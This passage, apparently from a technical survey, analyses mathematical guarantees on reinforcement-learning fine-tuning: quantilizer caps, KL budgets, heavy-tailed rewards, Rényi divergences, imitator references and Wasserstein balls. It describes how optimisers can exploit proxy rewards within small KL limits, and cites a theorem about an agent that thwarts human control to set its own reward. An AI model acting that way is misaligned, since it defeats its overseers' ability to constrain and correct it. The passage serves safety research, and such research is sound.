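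Both results describe the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. The tilted policy exists only if Z is finite, which excludes the heavy-tailed rewards discussed below, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their theorem holds for any distribution of rewards.

### Bounded rewards create a hidden cap

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Then exp(U/β) is at most exp(R/β). Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so Z is at least 1. The tilted policy's probability ratios therefore cannot exceed exp(R/β).

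This cap is easy to overlook because nobody sets it directly. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. By the quantilizer theorem, the tilted policy's expected cost is at most about 22,000 times the reference's, for any cost function. If H scores 1 and all other outputs score 0, the tilted policy produces H about 2.2% of the time, up from one in a million. Its KL divergence is only 0.19 nats, so a developer who monitored the divergence alone would see little reason for concern.

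The cap is also very sensitive to β, because halving β squares the cap. Halving β to 0.05 raises the cap to about 485 million and the probability of H from 2.2% to 99.8%. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) gives an upper bound of R/β on the tilted policy's divergence, and this bound increases only from 10 to 20 nats. If rewards have no upper limit, there is no such cap.

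A trained policy slightly below the optimum may also exceed the cap. By the identity in the proof, a policy whose objective is δ below the maximum has a divergence of δ/β from the tilted policy. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the divergence is 0.1 nats, enough to raise the probability of H from 2.2% to about 11%.

One way to get an explicit cap is to approximate the tilted policy by sampling. Soft best-of-N draws N outputs from the reference and picks one with probability proportional to exp(U/β). Phan and colleagues prove that the resulting policy never diverges further from the reference than the tilted policy does. They assume that the tilted policy's divergence is finite, but not that rewards are bounded. As with ordinary best-of-N, no probability ratio exceeds N.

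### What a KL budget allows for a rare event

A KL budget limits every policy that respects it, including those that training reaches by accident. To find the highest probability that it allows for H, sort all outputs into two groups, "H" and "not H". Let h be the reference's probability of H and p the optimised policy's. Merging outputs into groups can't increase the divergence, so

KL(π‖ρ) ≥ p · ln(p/h) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − h)]

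The two sides are equal when the optimised policy keeps the reference's proportions within each group. The highest allowed p therefore makes the right-hand side equal to the budget. The same calculation works if H is a large set of outputs, such as all texts that contain a working exploit.

The table gives the result for h = one in a million. The last two columns show a cap whose logarithm equals the budget.

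| KL budget | Highest probability of H under the budget | Cap with the same logarithm | Highest probability of H under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 1.01 | 1.01 in a million |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 2.72 | 2.7 in a million |
| 10 nats | 76% | 22,026 | 2.2% |

Even the smallest budget lets H become about 1,600 times as likely, because raising H's probability from h to p uses roughly p · ln(p/h) nats, and the logarithm changes slowly with h. If H were a thousand times rarer under the reference, the limit on its probability would fall by a factor of a thousand under a cap, but only from 9.5% to 5.9% under a budget of 1 nat.

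A simpler bound is useful for quick estimates. Because p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is never less than −ln 2, p is at most (budget + 0.69)/ln(1/h). To keep this bound at one in a thousand with a budget of 1 nat, the reference's failure probability h would have to be around e⁻¹⁶⁹³, which is too low for any practical test to establish.

These figures are worst cases. A policy reaches 9.5% at a divergence of 1 nat only if the proxy reward for H is high enough. For a tilted policy, if the proxy gives all other outputs the same score, it must score H about 11.6β higher. If it scores H lower than the other outputs, the tilted policy produces H less often than the reference does. Designers who rely on a KL budget to contain H are therefore relying on the proxy not to score H much higher than other outputs, even though the budget is supposed to protect them against errors in the proxy.

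### Heavy-tailed rewards defeat a KL limit

The KL budget limits how often a failure can happen, but its effect on expected reward or cost depends on how extreme the reference policy's rare values are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for some distributions the budget puts no limit on these expectations.

Let T(t) be the probability that an output of the reference policy has a reward above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if T(t) falls more slowly than every exponential, so that exp(a·t) · T(t) grows without limit for every a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution. The theorem is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any target mean reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy meets the target within the budget.

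The proof constructs such a policy using a number c and a much larger threshold t. It scales up the probabilities of all outputs with rewards above t until they total c/t, and scales down the rest so that all the probabilities still sum to 1.

The outputs above the threshold each have a reward above t and together have probability c/t, so they contribute more than c to the expected reward. The remaining outputs contribute nearly what they did before. The divergence is close to (c/t) · ln[(c/t)/T(t)], which is at most (c/t) · ln[1/T(t)] because c/t is less than 1. For a heavy tail, ln[1/T(t)] is eventually smaller than a·t for every a > 0, so the divergence is eventually smaller than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain in expected reward stays at c or more.

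For example, suppose that T(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, which gives the reference an average reward of 1.5. Take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives outputs above the threshold a total probability of 1%, and has an average reward of about 16.5 and a divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average reward is the same and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, with T(t) = exp(−t), the same construction has a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

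An exponential tail is the dividing line because of how KL divergence depends on rarity. Moving a given amount of probability onto a rare event adds KL divergence roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the event's rarity under the reference policy. Under an exponential tail, reward also grows in proportion to that logarithm, so favouring rarer outputs doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed per unit of reward. Under a heavy tail, reward grows faster than the logarithm, so rarer outputs need less KL divergence per unit of reward.

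Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem from reward distributions to language models. They assume that each step only appends a token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. They multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then derive the token probabilities from this new distribution by conditioning on the text so far.

**True utility need not rise at all.** Write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Suppose that V has a light upper tail, which falls at least exponentially, while X makes U heavy-tailed. Because KL(π‖π*) is never negative, the identity behind the tilted policy gives, for any policy π and any β for which the average on the right is finite,

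E_π[V] ≤ β · ln E_ρ[exp(V/β)] + β · KL(π‖ρ)

With a light tail, the first term on the right is finite for large β and approaches the reference's average utility as β increases. If β is fixed at a value large enough to bring that term close to the average, the second term vanishes as the divergence shrinks to zero. Along the sequence of policies in the construction, the expected proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while expected utility, in the limit, is no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

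"Catastrophic" here means losing all the benefit of optimisation, and the policy need not be worse than the reference. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so if harm is heavy-tailed under the reference, there are policies with almost no divergence and arbitrarily high expected harm. A cap of k would limit expected harm to k times the reference's.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed penalty β and a heavy-tailed proxy, the objective has no maximum, since reward can grow while the penalty vanishes. Kwa and colleagues think training would then be more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case utility might rise too. They are more pessimistic when developers hold the divergence at a fixed value. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the proxy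 and how extreme the exploits are. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, lowering the quality of normal answers reduces the divergence with little loss of reward, so the policy can exploit the proxy more often or more extremely without exceeding the fixed value.

A model with a limited text length has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward has a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem is then useful as an approximation when the largest rewards are so extreme that the hidden cap exp(R/β) is too large to be a meaningful limit. Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the open reward models they tested.

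Designers can remove the problem by using a bounded reward, although this may introduce a new error. The paper's example is a trading system whose returns really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same score.

### Light tails help if errors are independent of utility

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the tilted policy's expected utility grows without limit as β approaches zero.

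The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). When V and X are independent under the reference policy, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the tilted policy has the same expected utility as if developers had trained on V itself with the same β. This holds for every β only if the tails fall faster than every exponential, as a normal distribution's do. Otherwise, Z becomes infinite when β is small enough.

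The error still reduces the gain in utility, because tilting towards high X uses up some of the allowed divergence. Suppose that V and X are normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Optimising the proxy with a divergence limit of 10 nats then raises proxy reward by 10 and utility by 2. Without the error, utility would have risen by 4.47 under the same limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. An unbiased proxy, whose error averages zero at every level of utility, is not enough. In their counterexample, utility V is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards then nearly all come from outputs in this middle range, where large errors are possible. Kwa and colleagues say expected utility tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. A direct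 calculation gives a limit of 1, because outputs with higher utility within the range are still more likely to get a high proxy reward. With either limit, utility stops growing, even though every tail is light and the proxy is unbiased.

The same division between heavy and light tails appears without any KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues consider what is effectively a quantilizer, a policy restricted to outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose that the error X is independent of the utility V and has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and that V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. As the threshold rises, expected utility returns to the reference's average. This is because when a sum of two independent quantities with such tails is very large, it is usually because one of them is, and here that one is the error. If the error's tail instead falls faster than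 every exponential, expected utility grows without limit. A heavy-tailed error therefore also removes the benefit of a very selective quantilizer, but the quantilizer's limit on cost relative to the reference still holds.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace independence with other assumptions. If the true reward and the proxy are both bounded, the utility lost by training on the proxy is at most a constant times the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference. They infer that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n if the models' errors are independent and average zero for every output. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share. A small root-mean-square error also doesn't rule out a large error on a rare output, since an error of 1 on H alone gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.001. The constant depends on β and must become very large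 as β shrinks, because the tilted policy can then make H common.

Related guarantees for systems that learn their reward while they act also depend on light tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves a limit on how much performance such a system loses when its reward model is wrong. The proofs assume light-tailed noise and a limit on the reward model's error at every point. The paper leaves heavy tails as an open problem.

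### Total variation and chi-squared divergence

Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence would still allow rare harms to become much more likely. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. It is easy to interpret, since a limit of 0.01 means that no event becomes more than one percentage point more likely. Under that limit, however, the probability of H could rise from one in a million to about 1%. An output that the reference never produces could also reach a probability of 1%, although any KL limit would rule it out.

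Cohen and colleagues prove that when a policy maximises the proxy within a total variation limit, only proxy-optimal actions gain probability. For a single decision, if any other action gained probability, moving that gain to a proxy-optimal action would raise the expected proxy reward without increasing the total variation, so the policy could not have been optimal. They consider this a serious defect even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy, because they worry about cases in which proxy-optimal behaviour is harmful.

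Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL. It is the variance of the probability ratio under the reference:

χ²(π‖ρ) = Σ_y ρ(y) · [π(y)/ρ(y) − 1]²

The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio of the optimised policy's probability to the reference policy's, taken under the optimised policy, minus 1. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the KL penalty grows linearly with the log of this ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

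The change in expected cost is the covariance between the cost and the ratio. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

E_π[c] − E_ρ[c] ≤ √( χ²(π‖ρ) · Var_ρ(c) )

A cap of e guarantees a chi-squared divergence of at most e − 1, or 1.72. A policy limited only to that divergence can produce H with a probability of up to 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under a KL budget of 1 nat. The 0.13% is still about 480 times the 2.7 in a million that the cap allows. If H causes a loss of one million, the expected loss is at most about 1,300 under the chi-squared limit, 95,000 under the KL budget and 2.7 under the cap.

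The heavy-tail construction also produces a large chi-squared divergence. In the power-law example with t = 1,000, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. But the chi-squared bound requires the cost or reward to have a finite variance under the reference policy. With a heavier tail, such as T(t) = 1/t^1.5, the mean is finite but the variance is not. The construction then works under a limit on chi-squared divergence too, though still not under a cap.

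A further advantage is that a chi-squared limit can guarantee an improvement in true reward from a correlation alone. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and let r be their correlation. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The covariance bound limits how far the remainder can fall, which gives

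gain in true reward ≥ r · E_π[U] − √(1 − r²) · √( χ²(π‖ρ) − E_π[U]² )

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies to maximise a lower bound of this kind. The bound's second term penalises any shift away from the reference that does not raise the proxy. With r = 0.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of about 0.07. At the same divergence, a proxy gain of 0.7 gives a bound of −0.27, which does not guarantee any true gain.

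The second term vanishes if the probability ratio is linear in the proxy reward. The optimal policy under a small enough chi-squared limit has this form, so it improves on the reference whenever the correlation is positive. The KL optimum may not improve on the reference even then. Its ratio rises exponentially with the proxy reward, so a few outputs with extreme proxy rewards can outweigh the correlation across all the others.

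In tasks with many steps, a guarantee can depend on which distributions the divergence compares. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on the policy's action probabilities guarantees an improvement in true reward. Their positive result uses a divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Kwa and colleagues note that their objection to KL divergence also applies to occupancy measures.

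### A family from KL divergence to the cap

KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and the cap belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. A number called the order, α, determines how heavily they weigh large ratios. For α > 1,

D_α(π‖ρ) = [1/(α − 1)] · ln Σ_y ρ(y) · [π(y)/ρ(y)]^α

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. The divergence never decreases as α rises, so a given limit is stricter at higher α.

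*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α. Unless the limit is loose enough for the policy to produce only top-scoring outputs, this policy gives zero probability to outputs that score below some threshold t. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each remaining output by a factor proportional to (U − t) raised to the power 1/(α − 1), where U is the output's score. At α = 2, the factor increases linearly with the score above the threshold. As α goes to infinity, the power goes to zero and the factor becomes constant above the threshold, so the policy becomes a quantilizer.

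| Limit | How the best policy reweights the reference | What must be finite under the reference to bound the reward | Highest probability of H at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (α → 1) | exponentially in the reward | the average of exp(U/β) for some β | 9.5% |
| Chi-squared divergence (α = 2) | linearly above a threshold | the variance | 0.13% |
| Cap (α → ∞) | equally above a threshold | the mean | 0.00027% |

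Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergences to address the failure that Kwa and colleagues found. They assume that the chance of a reward further than t from its mean is at most 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ), for constants K and θ. When θ is below 1, this permits tails heavier than any exponential. A limit on any Rényi divergence with α above 1 then bounds the gain in expected proxy reward. When the divergence budget is large, the bound grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power 1/θ. For best-of-n, the bound grows like (ln n)^(1/θ) if an output's reward is also assumed to determine the distribution from which the output is drawn.

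The tail assumption excludes power laws, so it does not cover the example with T(t) = 1/t³. In that example, the variance bound still limits the gain under a chi-squared constraint. The bound of Zhang and colleagues rules out infinite proxy reward, but it includes constants that remain when the budget shrinks to zero, so it does not show that a small budget keeps the gain small. It also limits only the proxy reward, so it does not show whether the policy's true utility goes up or down.

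## Proofs about references that are learned imitations

The guarantees for quantilizers and KL budgets compare the optimised policy with the reference, so they are only as good as the reference. Designers can rarely compute the policy they trust. They may trust a group of careful people, for example, but nobody can calculate how likely those people are to write a given sentence. Designers therefore train a model to predict what the people would do, and use this imitator as the reference.

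Let τ be the policy of the people being imitated and ρ the imitator. Training keeps the optimised policy π close to ρ, but designers want it close to τ. In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues prove that closeness to ρ does not guarantee closeness to τ. They also prove that, for an idealised imitator, more training data barely helps.

### KL divergence has no triangle inequality

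KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees for ordinary distances that two towns each within 5 km of a third are within 10 km of each other. Cohen and colleagues show that for any ε above zero, both π and τ can be within ε of ρ while KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

The proof needs only two outputs, H and "not H". Let τ never produce H, and let ρ and π both produce it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1. KL(π‖ρ) is zero because π and ρ are identical, and KL(τ‖ρ) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite because it contains the term (ε/2) · ln[(ε/2)/0].

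Ordinary training can easily produce this situation. A model that learns to predict people minimises KL(τ‖ρ), which averages over outputs that people produce. Training therefore penalises the model heavily for giving too little probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little to something they never do. If people never produce H and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, KL(τ‖ρ) rises by only a millionth of a nat.

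Splitting the log ratio into two parts shows which errors matter:

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖ρ) + Σ_y π(y) · ln[ρ(y)/τ(y)]

The last term is how much the imitator overestimates the log-probability of the people producing an output, averaged over the optimised policy's outputs. Optimisation increases this term whenever the overestimated outputs score well on the proxy.

A cap limits the effect of such errors better. Let N be the set of outputs that people never produce. The imitator's probability for N is at most KL(τ‖ρ), so a policy with a cap of k produces something in N with probability at most k · KL(τ‖ρ). With a cap of 100 and a divergence of a millionth of a nat, this probability is at most one in ten thousand, far less than a KL budget of 10 nats would allow. But for long texts KL(τ‖ρ) may be several nats, which makes the bound greater than 1 and therefore useless.

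### The theorem on novel situations

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an imitator that makes the best possible use of its data, using a method called Solomonoff induction. The imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that could generate behaviour, and each extra bit of program length halves the initial weight. After each action by the people, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

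The theorem measures simplicity by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces or recognises something in a fixed programming language. A few dozen characters of code can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about a million bits long. The description length of an event is the length of the shortest program that determines from the history whether the event has happened. For example, "action number 1,000,000" has a shorter description than "action number 738,214".

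Let E be an event that happens now for the first time. Let U be the utility function that the optimiser maximises (the proxy reward), and let v be any target below the highest expected utility available. The theorem states that some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

KL(π‖ρ) ≤ K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits

over all its remaining actions. Here u is v multiplied by the probability that the predictor gives to the history so far. The constant d is the length of the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. (The published statement has a looser constant, but the proof supports this version.)

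The proof begins with a plan to search through possible policies until one has an expected utility above v, then follow it. The instructions are short even if the resulting behaviour is intricate, because they contain a goal and a search procedure rather than a list of actions.

Let Δ be the right-hand side of the bound. For any program s that the imitator weighs, we can build a program s′ that behaves like s until E happens and then follows the plan. s′ is at most Δ bits longer than s, so its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of s. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can change the ratio of their weights.

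The same construction works for every s, and all the weights sum to 1, so when E happens, the switching programs have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. They all predict that the people will now follow the plan, so the imitator gives every sequence of future actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the plan gives it. The log ratio of the plan's probability to the imitator's is therefore at most Δ bits, and so is its average under the plan, which is the KL divergence.

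Suppose, for illustration, that Δ is 200 bits, or 139 nats. Sampling from the imitator would almost certainly never produce the plan, but an optimiser with a budget of 139 nats can follow it with certainty. Spread over a million later actions, 139 nats averages 0.00014 nats per action, so a per-action limit would have to be extremely tight to prevent this. The optimiser can also wait for a suitable event E, because copying the imitator until then uses none of the budget.

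Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that can get near-maximal reward only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. A utility function that adds up rewards has a very short description, so K(U) is small. The bound does not depend on whether the people being imitated would ever behave this way.

### Why more data barely helps

The number of actions that people have demonstrated does not appear in the bound. E must be an event that has not happened before, so more data helps mainly by leaving fewer simple events that E could be. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof needs only clock times, because every moment is followed by a later one with a short description, such as step 10^100. They compare this to self-driving car developers, who keep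 meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

This result does not limit how long it takes for a simple event to occur, and the wait could be longer than any real deployment. The bound also depends weakly on the length of the history through u, because a program must specify roughly how improbable the history was. If the history's probability is around 2^(−1,000,000,000), it takes about 50 bits to describe a u that puts v within 1% of the best attainable utility. A history a thousand times longer adds only about 10 bits.

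The danger comes from optimising against the imitator. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator on its own would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that gained it would be imitating humans very poorly. This is consistent with the theorem, in which the imitator assigns the plan a tiny probability and the optimiser makes it likely.

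### Real networks are not ideal Bayesian predictors

Solomonoff induction would need unlimited computation, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic. They defend it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and conclude that increasingly careful learning systems deserve suspicion too. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. These are reasons to take the theorem seriously, but they don't give a value of Δ for any actual network.

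The plan is the hardest part to transfer to real networks. It is short to describe, but carrying it out requires searching through an enormous number of policies, and a network does only a limited amount of computation for each token. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) mention a more practical class of models, containing only programs whose running time grows in proportion to their input, which would generally exclude an exhaustive search. The penalty for switching would then depend on the length of the shortest fast program that earns a high reward. That program could be very long for an elaborate scheme to seize control, but short for a crude trick such as staying silent, which a policy based on the language model Mixtral learned to do in an experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

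The missing triangle inequality is still a problem for real networks. A standard language model gives every token a positive probability, so it overestimates the probability of any text that people would never write. A LessWrong reply to the paper compares the problem to adversarial examples, where an attacker maximises some function while staying close to a real image. The reply suggests applying the KL penalty at several scales, so that a text has to look normal both token by token and in summary, but notes that this needs testing.

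### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, the pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed for imitation alone. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people being imitated. When plausible models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the people what to do.

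To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. In the following example, α is 1%, so model C is excluded:

| Action | Model A (weight 70%) | Model B (29.5%) | Model C (0.5%) | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 80% | 60% | 0 | 73.7% | 60% |
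| Wait | 20% | 39% | 0 | 25.5% | 20% |
| H | 0 | 1% | 100% | 0.8% | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

Write ρ_α for the pessimistic imitator, and suppose that the people's true policy τ is among the plausible models. A minimum cannot exceed any of the numbers it is taken over, so ρ_α(y) ≤ τ(y) for every output y. Therefore

KL(π‖ρ_α) = Σ_y π(y) · ln[π(y)/ρ_α(y)] ≥ Σ_y π(y) · ln[π(y)/τ(y)] = KL(π‖τ)

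Because ρ_α ≤ τ, any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the people, and any cap relative to the imitator implies the same cap relative to the people. If people never produce H, then ρ_α(H) is zero, and a policy that gives H any positive probability exceeds every finite budget.

This repair also defeats the plan from the theorem. Programs that switch to the plan after E may still count as plausible, but because τ does too, the imitator cannot give the plan a higher probability than τ does. However, KL budgets are still weak against rare events if people themselves occasionally produce H.

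The guarantee holds only if the true policy τ stays plausible. Its weight can fall when people happen to act in a way that another model predicted better. But the reciprocal of that weight never rises on average, so the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its initial value w is at most δ. Setting α below δ · w therefore keeps τ plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸.

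*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to theories of how the world works. It bounds the probability of harm by a maximum over theories, whereas the pessimistic imitator takes a minimum over models of people. The paper's approach requires a definition of harm, which the imitator does not need.

### The price of pessimism

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12), where θ is the probability of asking for help at each step and |A| is the number of possible actions. Requests therefore become rarer over time, although they may never stop.

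The bound is far too loose to plan with. In the paper's toy example, a travel agency employee chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The example uses about half a million models of the employee and sets α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all models start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could make a request at every step for roughly 10⁵⁰ steps without violating it. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked about 487 times on average, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. These simulations suggest that the method can work much better than its proof guarantees, at least when the model class is small and contains the true model.

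The proof also covers only the imitator acting alone. An optimiser could ask less often, or steer towards situations where the models disagree. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies an agent that pursues reward and can make irreversible mistakes, but can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states. The paper proves that both the agent's number of requests and its regret (its shortfall in performance) grow more slowly than time. This supports the general idea of asking for help, but does not show that the agent stays within a KL budget.

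**There may be no admissible action.** If the plausible models disagree completely, the pessimistic imitator gives every action zero probability, and every policy that acts has infinite divergence from it. Even with partial disagreement, some divergence is unavoidable for a policy that always acts. When the imitator's probabilities sum to 80%, as in the table, the divergence is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, per decision. A total limit of 10 nats would allow at most 44 such decisions.

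Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimised policy decline to act, and ideally it would ask for help each time. Designers can give interrupted sequences a utility of zero, which encourages the policy to act whenever its budget allows.

Nobody has tested the pessimistic imitator as a reference for a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. It has to find the plausible models among all the programs in its class, and as many as 1/α models can be plausible at once (100 million when α is 10⁻⁸). Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

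The proof requires the model class to contain the people's exact policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is infeasible in many settings. Designers also need to estimate w to set α, and they concede that they have no general advice for doing so.

One LessWrong reply objects that the scheme works only until someone wants an AI to do what the demonstrators could not. Another argues that rewards can generalise further than behaviour, since a person might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken any of the intermediate steps. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect their method to allow decently superhuman performance, but not the best possible.

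### Approximations with several models

Consensus sampling, by Kalai and colleagues, is a practical method related to the pessimistic imitator. It picks one of several models at random and draws a candidate output from it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to this output, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. After R rejections, it abstains. With s = 1, the probability of each accepted output is proportional to the lowest probability that any model assigns it, which is the pessimistic rule applied to whole outputs.

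The sampler abstains instead of asking for help. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, the sampler set to s = 2 abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, or 35% for R = 10. Raising R makes abstention rarer but raises the limit on risk in proportion. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text, in which case the sampler would almost always abstain. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) addresses abstention by adding a requirement called liveness, which means that it must always be possible for the system to eventually give a usable answer, even a risky one.

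An ensemble could also serve as the reference for an optimised policy, since the lowest of several models' probabilities for a text is easy to compute. A KL budget against that minimum would also hold against the people's distribution if, for every text, at least one model did not overestimate the people's probability. This is a weaker requirement than having one exactly correct model, but models trained on similar data may overestimate the same texts. Kalai and colleagues describe a comparable difficulty with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), some of which work on many models.

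## Proofs about Wasserstein balls: a limit on how far outputs move

A Wasserstein ball limits how far a policy's outputs may move from the reference's, measured by a distance that designers choose, whereas caps and KL budgets limit how much likelier outputs may become. If similar outputs cause similar harm, the ball guarantees that expected harm rises only slightly. It gives much less protection when a small edit can make a safe output dangerous, which is common in text and code.

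### Couplings and a worked example

A coupling is a way of pairing the outputs of two policies. Formally, it is a joint distribution over pairs (y, y′) in which y has the reference's probabilities and y′ has the optimised policy's. Each coupling is also a plan for turning one distribution into the other, since γ(y, y′) is the amount of probability that moves from y to y′. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

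W₁(π, ρ) = min over couplings γ of Σ γ(y, y′) · d(y, y′)

Suppose that a medical chatbot can recommend one, two or four tablets, and that the distance between two answers is the difference in tablets. The reference gives these answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the optimised policy with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. One coupling is:

| Reference's answer | Optimised: one | Optimised: two | Optimised: four | Total |
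|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Two | 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Total | 30% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Only 20% of the probability moves, from one tablet to four, so the average distance is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Pairing the answers at random would give 1.38. No plan can have an average distance below 0.6, because the average recommendation rises from 1.9 to 2.5 tablets, and it cannot change by more than the average distance moved.

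The KL divergence between these policies is 0.12 nats. It would be the same if the largest answer were 40 tablets instead of four, whereas the Wasserstein distance would rise from 0.6 to 7.8.

Unlike KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality. This matters when the reference policy is a learned imitation of people. If the optimised policy is within ε of the imitator, and the imitator is within δ of the people, then the optimised policy is within ε + δ of the people. Peyré (2025) proves the inequality in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* by joining two couplings. One pairs the optimised policy's outputs with the imitator's, and the other pairs the imitator's outputs with human outputs. Joining them pairs each optimised output with a human output, at a distance no greater than the sum of the distances in the two original pairs.

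Designers still need evidence that δ is small. Ordinary training minimises a KL divergence, which guarantees a small Wasserstein distance only if the divergence is small and no two outputs are very far apart.

### What the ball guarantees

The ball of radius ε around the reference contains every policy with W₁(π, ρ) ≤ ε. A cost function c has slope at most L if the costs of any two outputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. For every such cost function and every policy in the ball,

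|E_π[c] − E_ρ[c]| ≤ L · ε

To prove this, we draw a pair of outputs, y and y′, from the optimal coupling, which minimises the average distance between them. The difference in the expected value of c is the average of c(y′) − c(y), which is at most L times that average distance. If each extra tablet adds at most 5 units of harm, the chatbot's expected harm rises by at most 3.

Conversely, any policy outside the ball breaks the limit for some cost function with slope at most L. This follows from the dual form of the distance given by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, in which W₁(π, ρ) is the largest value of E_π[f] − E_ρ[f] over all functions f with slope at most 1. The ball is therefore exactly the right constraint for designers who know only that the slope is at most L, just as Taylor's cap is for designers who know only that costs are non-negative.

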